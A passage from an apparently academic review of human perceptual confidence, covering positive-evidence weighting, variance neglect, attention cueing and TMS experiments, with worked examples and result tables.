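In the positive-evidence computation, confidence depends only on the larger of L and R. Suppose L = 1 and R = 2 in a weak display, and L = 3 and R = 4 in a strong one. The difference is 1 in both, so the choice is no easier in the strong display. But the larger number doubles from 2 to 4, so confidence rises.

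Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) proposed the rule in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, which used a method called reverse correlation. In one of their tasks, people watched two flickering patches and judged which was brighter on average. Each patch's brightness varied randomly from frame to frame, so on some trials a patch was unusually bright or dark. The experimenters sorted the trials by answer and confidence, then compared these fluctuations across the groups. If the chosen patch was brighter on high-confidence trials than on low-confidence ones, its brightness probably affected confidence. Fluctuations in both patches predicted choices, but only those in the chosen patch predicted confidence.

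*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis in four experiments. In the first, ten people judged the direction of moving dots. Stronger motion in the chosen direction raised confidence (p = 0.001), and motion in the opposite direction had no detectable effect (p = 0.81). In the other three, which used flickering patches and about a hundred people each, evidence for the unchosen patch reliably lowered confidence. These three results do not fit a rule that ignores opposing evidence, though people may still give it less weight than evidence for their choice.

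Unequal weights are enough to produce the overall-strength effect. If confidence rises by a for each unit of evidence for the chosen answer and falls by b for each unit against it, then

a × chosen − b × unchosen = ½(a + b)(chosen − unchosen) + ½(a − b)(chosen + unchosen)

When a is larger than b, the last term makes confidence rise with the total evidence. Mazor and colleagues tested this directly in their third experiment by making both patches slightly brighter on half of the trials. Confidence was 0.02 higher on those trials, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.002). Reverse correlation on the random brightness fluctuations in the same experiment showed no reliable effect of total brightness (p = 0.46), so this method can miss an effect this small.

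Reverse correlation also measures fluctuations on the screen, and nobody knows exactly how the brain turns these into L and R. The contrast between choices and confidence is less striking than it looks, because evidence counts as "for" or "against" an answer only once a person has chosen. As Mazor and colleagues point out, a choice therefore cannot be biased towards the evidence supporting it in the way a confidence rating can. Someone who looked at only one patch would still appear to use both kinds of evidence when choosing, because they would choose that patch if it was bright and the other if it was dark.

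### Evidence recorded from the brain

Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, tried to measure evidence closer to the decision. They recorded from electrodes implanted in six people with epilepsy. The patients saw blurry pictures of faces and houses, and pressed one of four buttons to give an answer and a confidence level. They were right 81% of the time.

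The researchers trained a program to recognise from the patients' brain activity whether a picture was a face or a house. On every trial, the program produced one score for "face" evidence and another for "house" evidence. The balance between the scores predicted the patients' decisions better than the score for the chosen answer alone. Adding the opposing score made no reliable difference to predictions of their confidence (p = 0.53). In a comparison of simulated observers, the positive-evidence rule, which counts only evidence for the chosen answer, predicted confidence better than the balance rule in 72.8% of cases, where chance is 50%.

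This is modest support from a small group of participants. The recordings may have been too noisy to show an improvement, so Peters and colleagues estimated the noise from how well brain activity predicted decisions. Given that noise, brain activity predicted accuracy about as well as expected if accuracy and confidence depended on the same quantity, but it predicted confidence less well than expected. They conclude that the opposing evidence was present in the brain, but that participants made too little use of it when rating their confidence. Extra noise in the ratings could also explain why confidence was harder to predict.

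### When sensitivity rises and meta-d′ falls

Under the positive-evidence computation, making one of two stimuli stronger should raise d′ but lower meta-d′ for some answers. Maniscalco, Peters and Lau (2016) tested this prediction in *Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation between performance and metacognitive sensitivity*.

Suppose left-tilted gratings always have a strength of 1, while the experimenter raises the strength of right-tilted gratings from 1 to 2. L and R each have a standard deviation of 1, and each has a mean of 0 when its tilt is absent. A person wrongly answers "left" to a strong right-tilted grating only when the evidence for "left" exceeds the strong evidence for "right", so these errors are rare, but L is high when they happen. The table shows the averages for "left" answers.

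| Strength of right-tilted gratings | d′ | L when "left" is correct | L when "left" is wrong | L − R when "left" is correct | L − R when "left" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 0.64 |

When right-tilted gratings are strong, someone who rates confidence only by L, the evidence for left, is about as confident in wrong "left" answers as in correct ones. As the gratings get stronger, meta-d′ for "left" answers falls to about zero while d′ rises. Someone who rates confidence by the difference between the evidence for left and right becomes less confident in the wrong "left" answers.

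Maniscalco and colleagues found the predicted dissociation in people's ratings, which is stronger evidence for the rule than a general rise in confidence. But it isn't conclusive, because strong right-tilted gratings may also produce more variable evidence. If they do, the few errors they cause will sometimes come from extreme values of x, and people will be confident in those errors even if they use the difference.

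### Predictions that fail

The positive-evidence rule has done poorly in most direct comparisons with other models. Rahnev reports that when he and Medha Shekhar compared 13 models of confidence, it ranked 12th, 11th and 2nd in three experiments. Its rank varied because it always predicts higher confidence on easier trials, even when people are wrong. In the third experiment, confidence did rise on easier trials for both errors and correct answers. Many tasks produce the folded-X pattern, which the rule cannot reproduce.

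Rising confidence on errors isn't unique to this rule either. Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulated observers showed it when they had separate evidence about difficulty. In the "weighted evidence and visibility" model, this evidence is an impression of how visible the stimulus is, but according to Rahnev, nobody has yet used the model to explain a known confidence-accuracy dissociation.

Rahnev also gives an example in which the positive-evidence computation predicts a confidence difference in the wrong direction. People see two circles and decide which has more dots. One pair has 100 and 80 dots, and the other has 100 and 99. In the simulation, the evidence for each circle comes from a normal distribution centred on its true number of dots, with a standard deviation of 15. The observer chooses the circle with the higher value.

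| | 100 and 80 dots | 100 and 99 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 83% | 52% |
| High confidence if the chosen value is above 110 | 27% | 43% |
| High confidence if the difference is above 15 | 64% | 48% |

When the second circle has 99 dots, both circles have a good chance of producing a value above 110. The positive-evidence rule therefore gives high confidence more often on this pair, which is almost impossible to judge, than on the easier pair. The difference rule lowers confidence when the two values are close. People are less accurate and less confident with the harder pair, as the difference rule predicts.

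This example rules out only the strict version of the rule. With the same numbers, average confidence is in the right order once the losing circle has a little under half the weight of the winning one. People could therefore give more weight to the evidence for their choice and still be less confident about 100 against 99. Rahnev notes that at least one model comparison did not support this weaker version, but the weaker version fits the results of Mazor's larger experiments better than the strict rule does.

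### Misjudging how variable the evidence is

According to the variance neglect explanation, stronger stimuli make the internal evidence more variable, and people do not move their confidence cutoffs far enough to compensate. This explains the effect without giving the chosen answer any special weight. Early versions assumed that people did not adjust their cutoffs at all. Denison and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2018 by showing that people can account at least partly for changes in their own uncertainty.

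Confidence still dissociates from d′ when people only partly adjust their cutoffs. In the earlier example with equal d′ but different spreads, cutoffs of 1.5 and 3 gave high confidence on 18% of trials in both conditions. If the person moves partway towards a single cutoff, using 1.8 and 2.6, high confidence occurs on 11% of trials in the less variable condition and 25% in the more variable one.

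Rahnev calls this pull between cutoffs "criterion attraction", and tested it in 2021 by mixing trials with low and high external noise. Accuracy and response times were the same in both conditions, but confidence differed greatly. People used different cutoffs for the two kinds of trial, but the difference was too small to make confidence equal. Adding the noise to the stimuli also reduced the need to guess how variable the internal evidence was.

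People also adjust surprisingly little to a task's difficulty. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, compared the idea that a confidence cutoff represents a fixed amount of evidence with the idea that it represents a fixed probability of being right. With a standard deviation of 1, the earlier formula for the log odds of being right, 2μx/σ², becomes d′ × x. A cutoff at x = 1 therefore means a 62% chance of being right when d′ is 0.5, but 88% when d′ is 2. Someone who wanted "high confidence" to mean the same probability throughout would have to move the cutoff closer to zero on easy trials.

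In the first experiment, 20 people judged the tilt of gratings at three contrasts, for 2,800 trials each. From the hardest to the easiest contrast, their cutoffs changed little when measured in evidence (an average change score of 0.09) but much more when measured in log odds (0.44). People still barely moved their cutoffs in two further experiments, in which the researchers either told them the difficulty before each trial or kept it the same for 120 trials in a row.

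This makes variance neglect more plausible, because people failed to make a similar adjustment even when they had the information they needed. But the experiments changed task difficulty and did not match accuracy. Xue and colleagues also measured the cutoffs in standard deviations of the evidence, which would hide part of any change in the size of the noise.

*Exploring the Neural Basis of Stimulus-Driven Overconfidence* (Zezelic, Sandhaeger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct support for the idea that the internal evidence spreads out. The study used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Thirty-seven people judged which of two orientations was stronger. The orientations were either both strong or both weak, and the researchers set the stimuli to give about 66% accuracy in each case. Accuracy did not differ reliably,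 but people were more confident when both orientations were strong.

The researchers used the recordings to extract a signal that carried information about the choice. With strong stimuli, the signal had a higher mean (p = 0.01) and a higher variance (p = 0.02), as variance neglect requires. However, both tests were one-tailed, and a signal measured outside the head only roughly reflects the evidence people use. The result also doesn't show whether people kept the same cutoffs. It would be more convincing if the people whose signals spread out most also showed the largest rise in confidence.

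Shekhar and Rahnev measured the internal evidence directly in image-recognition networks. Strong stimuli made that evidence more variable and produced the same dissociation. This result is part of why Rahnev favours variance neglect as the explanation in people.

### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People often rate their confidence a second or more after seeing the stimulus. In that time they might gather more evidence, as in the postdecisional model, or remember a strong stimulus as clearer than it was. In *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, Samaha and Denison (2022) tried to prevent both.

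The 23 participants judged the tilt of a grating in noise and gave both their answer and a high or low confidence rating with a single key press. In some blocks the grating appeared for 50 milliseconds. In others it stayed on the screen until the person responded, so they did not have to remember it. The experimenters adjusted the contrast separately for each person to match accuracy between strong and weak stimuli.

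Accuracy was 78% for strong stimuli and 79% for weak ones. Confidence was rated 1 for low or 2 for high, and it averaged 1.56 for strong stimuli and 1.53 for weak ones. People therefore reported high confidence on about three more trials in every hundred when the stimuli were strong (p = 0.034). This effect did not reliably depend on how long the grating was visible. Response times did not differ reliably between strong and weak stimuli, so faster decisions cannot easily explain the rise in confidence.

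The results count strongly against a memory explanation, but less strongly against the explanation that people gather more evidence after deciding. People might decide silently, keep looking, and only then press a key. Samaha and Denison point out that, to explain the effect, this extra evidence would have to favour the chosen answer more when the stimulus is stronger, without making people change their minds more often. An earlier experiment by Samaha's group makes this less likely. The effect persisted when people waited up to 12 seconds before responding, which gave them plenty of time to revise their answers.

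In the 2022 experiment, the confidence cutoff fell from 0.87 to 0.79 standard deviations of the evidence when the stimuli were strong. How well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to d′, did not change reliably. Variance neglect would produce this pattern, because a fixed cutoff equals fewer standard deviations when the evidence is more spread out.

The size of the shift suggests that any neglect was far from complete. If people had kept exactly the same cutoff, a shift of this size would mean that the evidence became only about 10% more variable, even though the contrast of the display noise had doubled. Either the visual system had already damped most of the extra variation or people had adjusted for most of it.

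### Considering more than two possibilities

The overall-strength effect could also arise because participants calculate their confidence correctly but over the wrong set of possibilities. The experimenter knows that a grating must tilt left or right, but the participant may also consider other possibilities, such as different patterns or features. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming, 2026) works out what an ideal observer would do in that case.

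Suppose the observer considers k equally likely stimuli and has evidence x₁, x₂, … xₖ for them. The evidence for the true stimulus has a mean of μ, the rest have a mean of 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the chosen stimulus a is

P(a | x) = exp(μxₐ) / [exp(μx₁) + exp(μx₂) + … + exp(μxₖ)]

Dividing by the sum, called normalisation, makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two possibilities, x₁ and x₂ affect confidence only through the difference between them. For example, if μ = 1 and the evidence is 1 for the chosen tilt and 0 for the other, confidence is 73%. Raising both evidence values by 1 leaves confidence at 73%.

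If we add eight other possibilities, each with evidence of 0, confidence in the chosen tilt in the weak display is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 8), or 23%. Raising the evidence for both tilts by 1 gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 8), or 41%. The choice between left and right is as hard as before, but both tilts are now more plausible relative to the other eight possibilities. Confidence rises because the observer is partly judging whether the stimulus was a tilted grating at all.

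The same formula gives the relative influence of supporting and opposing evidence. For an unchosen possibility i, the ratio is

1 + Σ exp(μ(xⱼ − xᵢ))

where the sum runs over every possibility j other than a and i. With only two possibilities the sum is empty, so the ratio is 1 and both kinds of evidence count equally. Every additional possibility raises the ratio. An ideal observer who weighs many possibilities will therefore look much like someone using the positive-evidence computation.

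Whether this is rational depends on what the observer initially believes is possible. Someone who fully accepted that only left and right were possible would ignore the other eight. Kozyra and colleagues suggest testing the idea by leading people to expect a wider range of stimuli while showing them the same ones, which should increase the effect on confidence. They found such an increase in neural networks trained on more kinds of digit, but testing people would give better evidence about human confidence.

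Experiments with several options have given mixed results. Rahnev describes a study by Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev in which people judged which of several colours had the most dots. They were less accurate but more confident with three colours (for example, 100, 80 and 60 dots) than with five (100, 80, 30, 30 and 30). Yet in two other studies, adding an obviously wrong third option raised confidence without changing accuracy.

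The study also found a dissociation with the number of options fixed at three. People were more accurate but less confident when the counts were 98, 72 and 72 than when they were 98, 84 and 48. This slightly favours the positive-evidence computation, which predicts high confidence on 22% of trials with the first set and 24% with the second, using the standard deviation and cutoff from Rahnev's simulation. A rule that compares the winner with the runner-up, using a cutoff of 15, gives about 59% and 56%, the wrong order. But the positive-evidence computation predicts almost no difference in confidence between the displays with three and five colours, and people's confidence did differ between them.

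### Searching for a signal

Mazor and colleagues tested a different group of rational explanations. They simulated observers who knew the task's structure and the properties of their own sensory noise, and who rated confidence as the probability of being right. Confidence did not rise with total evidence in observers with constant noise or in observers who attended mostly to one randomly chosen patch.

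Two changes did produce the effect, and neither required a special rule for confidence. In one model, stronger signals were noisier, as they usually are in nerve cells. In the other, observers paid more attention to whichever patch seemed more likely to contain the signal.

People then did a detection task, in which they had to say whether either patch was brighter than the background. Only one patch could contain a signal, but they did not know which. Extra brightness in either patch should therefore make a rational observer more likely to answer "yes", and all four models predicted this.

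When the patch without a signal happened to be brighter, the effect reversed, and people were less likely to report a signal and less confident when they did. This happened in all four experiments, including the one with moving dots. People seemed to compare the two patches even though the task was to find a signal in either.

In the last two experiments, comparing the patches may have made sense, because the experimenters sometimes shifted both towards the signal. Those shifts can't explain why people compared the patches in the first two experiments, which had none. The models can therefore account for the usual effect on confidence when people choose between two options, but their description of how people weigh evidence is incomplete. Mazor and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may share a mechanism. They found no reliable correlation between a person's weighting in the two tasks,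 although their measurements for individuals were too noisy to rule it out.

### When opposing evidence matters more

Evidence against a choice can influence confidence more than evidence for it. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025) reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who had done Boldt's earlier red-or-blue task with eight coloured shapes. When the average colour was red, confidence depended mostly on how blue the bluest shapes were, and much less on how red the reddest shapes were.

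The explanation the researchers tested was robust averaging, the tendency to give extreme items less weight. In their model, a shape whose colour lies C from the red-blue boundary contributes

E = 2 / (1 + exp(−C/d)) − 1

where a smaller d means stronger compression of extreme colours. With d = 0.05, a change in C from 0.15 to 0.20 adds only 0.06 to E. A change of the same size across the boundary, from −0.025 to 0.025, adds 0.49. In a mostly red display, the bluest shapes tend to lie nearest the boundary, so differences among them have the most effect.

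The best of seven models used this compression for both choices and confidence. It reproduced the stronger influence of opposing colours even though the researchers had fitted it only to average accuracy and confidence. A version of the positive-evidence computation fitted worst. In a new experiment, 32 people judged the same purple displays against either blue or red ones. Bluish shapes influenced confidence more when the alternative was blue, and reddish shapes did when it was red, so the weights depended on where the boundary lay as well as on the colours.

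Boldt and colleagues suggest that this result and the positive-evidence bias come from different kinds of task. Red and blue are opposite ends of one scale, while a face and a house provide separate kinds of evidence, one of which people may be able to ignore. Nobody has yet tested whether the same people's weights change between the two kinds of task, as this explanation predicts.

### Do any of these explanations need a second-order process?

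A first-order observer bases its choice and its confidence rating on the same evidence. Such an observer can account for variance neglect, even when people partly adjust their cutoffs, because it can also have an estimate of its own noise. The ideal observers in Kozyra's and Mazor's models are first-order too.

The positive-evidence computation treats evidence differently depending on the choice, but a system can follow this rule without inspecting its own choice. It can compare L with R to choose an answer and use the larger value as its confidence. This is also a first-order process because both responses come from the same pair of numbers, although a single number such as R − L is not enough to explain both responses. The postdecisional model shows that late evidence does not require a second-order process either.

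The best hint of a separate process in these experiments comes from brain recordings by Peters and colleagues. In at least half of the patients, activity predicted the decision from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but confidence only from about 450 milliseconds. Electrodes at the back of the brain contributed most to predicting decisions, while the activity that predicted confidence was more widespread. These differences could come from a separate evaluation of the decision, or from a single stream of evidence that other brain areas later convert into a rating. To tell which, an experimenter would need to change the activity that predicts confidence without changing the evidence behind the choice.

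## Changing attention instead of the stimulus

When people rate a high-contrast grating with more confidence than a faint one, they may just be responding to the contrast. Experimenters can avoid this problem by manipulating attention instead. If identical gratings appear on the left and right of a screen and a person attends to the left one, that grating will usually produce better internal evidence.

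Experimenters usually direct attention with a cue. In *Humans incorporate attention-dependent uncertainty into perceptual decisions and confidence*, Denison, Adler and colleagues (2018) had people keep their eyes on a central dot while a cue pointed to either one or all of four places on the screen. Four gratings then appeared for 80 milliseconds, one in each place. Only after the gratings had vanished did a second marker show which one to judge. The cue had pointed to that grating's place alone on two thirds of trials, to a different place on a sixth, and to all four places on the remaining sixth. The experimenters used an eye tracker to check that people kept looking at the dot, because eye movements would have changed the image on the retina as well as attention.

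The experimenter then has to decide whether to match contrast or accuracy. If contrast is equal, people judge attended gratings more accurately, so they may be right to feel more confident about them. A dissociation would then mean that confidence rose by more or by less than accuracy, which is hard to establish because the two have no common scale. The experimenter can instead raise the contrast of the unattended gratings until accuracy is equal. This makes confidence easy to compare, but because the stimuli now differ, an effect of overall stimulus strength could be mistaken for an effect of attention.

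### Does attention make people more confident?

Wilimzig and colleagues (2008) cued people to the striped patch they would most likely have to judge, then showed them the patches. As Rahnev describes the result, attention made people more accurate but did not affect their confidence.

Wilimzig's instructions may have hidden an effect of attention on confidence, because participants had to answer as quickly and accurately as possible. Zizlsperger, Sauvigny and Haarmeier (2012) argue in *Selective Attention Increases Choice Certainty in Human Decision Making* that people under time pressure may respond as soon as they reach a minimum level of certainty. Attention would then make them reach that level sooner without making them more certain. Consistent with this, Wilimzig's participants answered 15 to 49% faster with attention when confidence was the same.

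Zizlsperger and colleagues got a different result without putting such pressure on people. A cloud of dots appeared on each side of the screen, and an arrow told people which one to attend to. People then judged which of four directions the dots were moving in and rated their confidence. On 20% of trials they had to judge the cloud they had not attended to. Attention raised both accuracy and confidence, but it raised confidence more (p < 0.001). The same happened when people bet 1 or 10 points on each answer. In a version where people attended to red or green dots, the difference between the two increases was reliable for ratings (p = 0.009) but not for bets (p = 0.096).

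To compare the increases in accuracy and confidence, the researchers divided each by its own standard deviation. This can make equal changes look unequal. Suppose attention raises both accuracy and confidence by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation is 25 points for accuracy and 15 for confidence, the standardized increases are 0.40 for accuracy and 0.67 for confidence.

Attention also raised confidence on errors, so better performance alone could not explain the increase. Zizlsperger and colleagues conclude that choice and confidence have partly separate mechanisms. But a first-order observer who knows how noisy each cloud's evidence is would show the same pattern. For example, if attention halves σ in a two-choice task, so that μ/σ rises from 0.5 to 1, the average error lies 0.53 standard deviations from the criterion instead of 0.64. Evidence at those distances warrants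 74% confidence with attention and about 65% without it, by the formula 2μx/σ².

*The Influence of Endogenous and Exogenous Spatial Attention on Decision Confidence* (Kurtz, Shapcott and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of drawing attention. A target grating appeared in one of eight locations, and people turned another grating to match its orientation. On some trials, a line in the centre of the screen pointed to the target's location for at least 300 milliseconds, long enough for people to shift their attention voluntarily. On others, a dot flashed beside the location for 16 milliseconds and drew attention by reflex. Both cues always indicated the correct location.

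| | No cue | Flash | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 27.5° | 25.1° | 23.6° |
| Average confidence (0 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Both cues made the 23 people in the analysis more accurate, but only the line made them more confident. Confidence differed reliably between the two cues (p = 0.002). Accuracy did not differ reliably (p = 0.57), although the average error was 1.5° smaller with the line.

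Kurtz and colleagues also found higher confidence after the line when they compared trials with similar errors. However, differences in lucky guessing could explain this, as they could in the moving-dot task that sorted errors into bins.

Attention can also improve people's accuracy without raising their confidence. In *Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence*, Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2019) asked people to report two marked letters from a rapid stream. When the second letter came so soon after the first that both fell within one brief episode of attention, people were strongly underconfident about the second. According to Rahnev, they identified this letter much more accurately than letters that came slightly later, but were no more confident.

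### Why unattended stimuli might seem clearer

The idea of variance neglect came from an attention experiment. In 2011, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues used an arrow to direct people's attention to one diagonal pair of patches, then asked whether one of the pairs contained a faint grating. On 30% of trials, they asked about the unattended pair. They adjusted the contrasts so that d′ was about the same for attended and unattended pairs. People said "yes" more readily for the unattended pair (p = 0.028), whether or not a grating was there.

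In another of the 2011 experiments, a grating was always present, and people reported its tilt and rated how visible the tilt was. With d′ matched, they gave higher visibility ratings to unattended gratings (p = 0.017). The unattended gratings had more contrast, so the researchers also ran a version with equal contrasts. At the two lowest of four contrasts, unattended gratings still got higher ratings (p = 0.06 and p = 0.04), even though attention generally improved d′. At the highest contrast, attended gratings got higher ratings. The low-contrast result is the most interesting because a difference in the stimuli cannot explain it, but only six people took part.

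The researchers proposed that attention makes internal evidence less variable and that people use the same cutoffs whether or not they are attending. This can explain why the result reversed at high contrast. Suppose the evidence, x, has a standard deviation of 1 with attention and 2 without it, and people report high visibility when x is more than 1.5 from zero.

| | Weak signal (μ = 0.5) | Strong signal (μ = 3) |
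|---|---|---|
| Correct, attended | 69% | 99.9% |
| Correct, unattended | 60% | 93% |
| High visibility, attended | 18% | 93% |
| High visibility, unattended | 47% | 79% |

The average weak signal falls short of the cutoff, so extra noise often pushes x past it. The average strong signal is beyond the cutoff, so extra noise more often pulls x back. When the 2011 researchers fitted this kind of model to their data, attention appeared to reduce the standard deviation by about half. Models in which attention changed only the average evidence fitted worse.

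The same reasoning should apply to the edges of vision, which usually receive less attention. Rahnev reports that people tend to say "yes" more readily when detecting things there, but different experiments on confidence have found overconfidence, underconfidence and no dissociation.

### Can people allow for their own inattention?

Denison and colleagues point out that you can't tell from an ordinary detection task whether people kept the same cutoff. Suppose that with attention, the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1.5 when a grating is present and 0 when it is absent. Someone with a cutoff of 1.2 will say "yes" to 62% of gratings and 12% of blanks. If they say "yes" to 82% of gratings and 27% of blanks without attention, their d′ is still 1.5.

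Variance neglect could explain this. The standard deviation may have doubled to 2 and the average for gratings risen to 3 because of their higher contrast, while the cutoff stayed at 1.2. But the person could also have lowered their cutoff to 0.6 while the evidence stayed exactly as it was with attention, which would produce the same percentages.

Denison and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the evidence has known units, degrees of tilt. The gratings came from two categories, both centred on horizontal. Tilts had a standard deviation of 3° in the narrow category and 12° in the wide one. A nearly horizontal grating probably belongs to the narrow category and a steep one to the wide category, but the best boundary between them depends on how precisely a person sees the tilt. If the noise in the perceived tilt has a standard deviation of σ degrees, the best boundary b on either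 side of horizontal is given by

b² = [(σ² + 9)(σ² + 144) / 135] × ln[(σ² + 144) / (σ² + 9)]

The boundary b is 5.2° with no noise, 8.3° when σ is 5°, and 12.6° when σ is 10°. It rises because noise can make even a narrow-category grating look quite tilted. People who take their inattention into account should therefore move the boundary outwards for unattended gratings.

Most of the 12 people moved their boundaries with attention. The boundaries were 7.5° further out on average when the cue had pointed to the wrong grating than when it had pointed to the right one. People were also more accurate and more confident about attended gratings. Models in which the boundaries for choices and confidence moved with attention predicted the responses much better than a model with fixed boundaries. Simple rules that moved the boundary in proportion to the noise, or to its square, predicted them slightly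 better than the Bayesian model, so people were not necessarily calculating probabilities.

This is good evidence against complete variance neglect in this task, but it does not show that the 2011 explanation was wrong. Denison's participants judged the exact tilt of a grating, while those in 2011 looked for faint signals in noise. Denison and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their boundaries for precise features but not for signal strength. They also screened 28 people and invited 13 to the main experiment, because the models would be impossible to tell apart if the cue had only a small effect on accuracy.

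Mixing the trials may also make people's cutoffs more alike through criterion attraction. In many experiments, researchers could check this by running the conditions in separate blocks, but a block of only wrong cues wouldn't work because people would soon stop following them. Confidence leak matters less when the order is random, since attended and unattended trials are then equally likely to follow an easy trial.

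### Visibility is not confidence

The 2011 experiments measured visibility, which is how clearly a person saw something, rather than confidence in the answer. Someone can see a grating clearly and still be unsure whether it tilts one degree left or right, or be confident that a patch contained nothing. If two gratings are equally hard to judge but one looks clearer, rating it as more visible is not a mistake. Participants rated how visible the tilt was rather than how bright the patch looked, which makes their ratings closer to confidence ratings but not the same.

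A large adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views work on a joint test, has since re-examined visibility (Tian, Maniscalco and colleagues, 2025). The team included Denison, as well as Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, who had both worked on the 2011 experiments. According to Rahnev, it concluded that attention raises visibility more than it raises accuracy. This implies that attended stimuli would look clearer than unattended ones if accuracy were equal, which appears to contradict the 2011 result. Variance neglect with fixed cutoffs predicts that the unattended stimuli would look clearer.

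The new result deserves considerable weight on visibility because researchers from both earlier projects took part. But the collaboration did not measure confidence, so it does not settle whether attention makes people overconfident or underconfident. The evidence on detection is more consistent, and Rahnev still considers it clear that people say "yes" more readily when they are not attending.

### What people learn from the cue

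A cue changes what people know as well as how well they see. Someone told by an arrow to attend to the left may feel less sure about a grating on the right just because they remember the arrow. Kurtz and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reported more confidence after the line because they thought they ought to be more certain. The flash may also have lowered people's ratings by surprising them or making them feel rushed. Four of the 28 people originally tested came from the researchers' own lab, including the first author, and may have known what to expect.

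Zizlsperger and colleagues tested whether people had learned during the experiment that they did badly on unattended trials. Six people repeated the task with stronger motion in the unattended clouds, which raised their accuracy there to 80%, compared with 76% for attended clouds. Attention still raised confidence more than accuracy on trials with the same motion coherence. Learning during the task therefore does not explain the effect, but people may have already believed that they see better where they attend.

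Researchers have a similar dispute about whether attention changes how things look. Schneider and Komlos (2008), in *Attention biases decisions but does not alter appearance*, argue that decision bias can explain the reported effects on appearance. People may favour a cued stimulus when unsure, even if it looks no different.

Cueing experiments with identical stimuli show that confidence depends on more than the stimulus, but not that people monitor their own attention. Denison and colleagues suggest that people might do so, but also that unattended gratings may have a lower effective contrast, as if they were fainter. People could then allow for the extra uncertainty without monitoring anything. They could also adjust their confidence by remembering the arrow, which would not require a second look at the evidence.

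Researchers can avoid this problem by using natural changes in attention. In 2012, Rahnev, Bahdo and colleagues measured activity in the dorsal attention network, a group of brain areas that help direct attention, just before each stimulus appeared. People were more confident when the network had been less active, and responses in a motion-sensitive part of their visual cortex were more variable. This fits variance neglect. If people had noticed their inattention and lowered their confidence to match, they would have been less confident when the network was less active. But the researchers only observed the changes in brain activity, so something else, such as alertness, could have affected both attention and confidence.

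## Stimulating the brain during a decision

Recordings can show that brain activity and confidence change together, but not that one causes the other. To test whether the activity affects confidence, experimenters can change it directly while keeping the display the same. If confidence then changes, the contrast or motion in the display can't be the reason.

Researchers usually stimulate the human brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). A brief current in a coil on the scalp creates a magnetic field, which passes through the skull and drives a current in the cortex underneath. This second current disturbs the firing of nerve cells. A strong pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand twitch, and one over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, can hide a real stimulus or produce an illusory flash called a phosphene.

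A single pulse acts for a fraction of a second, so experimenters can aim it at one stage of a trial. Repeated stimulation changes how readily the cortex responds, and the change lasts for minutes. In theta-burst stimulation, a common form, people may receive 300 pulses in 20 seconds before starting the task. The pulses therefore don't distract them during the trials, but experimenters can't tell which stage of the decision the stimulation affected.

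The coil also clicks and taps the scalp, which might startle people and change their confidence. Experimenters therefore compare the pulse with an equally strong one over a control site, often the top of the head, or with a sham pulse that imitates the sensation without stimulating the brain in the same way.

### Weak pulses to the visual cortex

In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy but increases decision confidence*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012) analysed data from six people who judged whether a tiny bar tilted left or right. One key press gave both the answer and a high or low confidence rating. The experimenters used strong pulses to find where each person saw phosphenes, then showed the bar in that place. They delivered a pulse 100 milliseconds after each bar, at 80% of the strength needed for phosphenes. They aimed it at the visual cortex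 in half of the blocks and at the top of the head in the other half.

Stimulating the visual cortex lowered d′ in all six people, by 0.16 on average (p = 0.006), which reduced their accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Confidence rose in five people and stayed the same in the sixth (p = 0.01). Nobody noticed any difference in the bars.

The best of five models explained this by variance neglect, meaning that the pulse raised the standard deviation of the internal evidence by about 12% but people kept the same confidence cutoffs. An increase of that size would lower d′ from 1.5 to 1.34, which matches the measured loss. Two models with separate conscious and unconscious channels did worse.

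However, all five models assumed that the cutoffs stayed the same. As in the attention experiments, people's responses alone can't confirm this, because a 12% rise in noise has exactly the same effect on responses as weakening the signal by about 11% and moving the cutoffs about 11% closer to zero. People could have moved their cutoffs, because the experimenters stimulated the two sites in separate blocks and had encouraged people beforehand to use both ratings about equally.

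Rahnev and colleagues think this unlikely, because deliberate adjustment should have widened the gap in high-confidence ratings as people gained experience of both sites. Instead, the gap shrank from 8.6 percentage points between the first blocks for each site to 2.1 and 3.6 in later blocks. They acknowledge that only mixing the two sites within blocks would settle the matter.

Pulses to the visual cortex can improve vision as well as impair it. In *Enhanced visual perception with occipital transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Mulckhuyse, Kelley and colleagues (2011) found that a weak pulse 150 or 200 milliseconds before a stimulus improved people's judgements of it.

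### Choosing the clearer of two bars

*Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* (Peters, Fesi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether reluctance to report seeing something could explain the blindsight-like responses that TMS can produce in healthy people. On each trial, each of the 14 participants saw two tilted bars one after the other and received a pulse with only one of them. They reported both tilts, then said which bar had been more visible, a comparison that avoids confidence cutoffs.

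The pulses suppressed vision, lowering d′ by 1.11 on average. When both intervals were blank, people chose the stimulated one as "more visible" 61% of the time (p = 0.046), although someone who knew about the added noise should have trusted that interval less. A model that assumed people were unaware of the noise predicted 58%, and one that assumed they fully allowed for it predicted 43%. A third model estimated that people allowed for about 4% of the noise.

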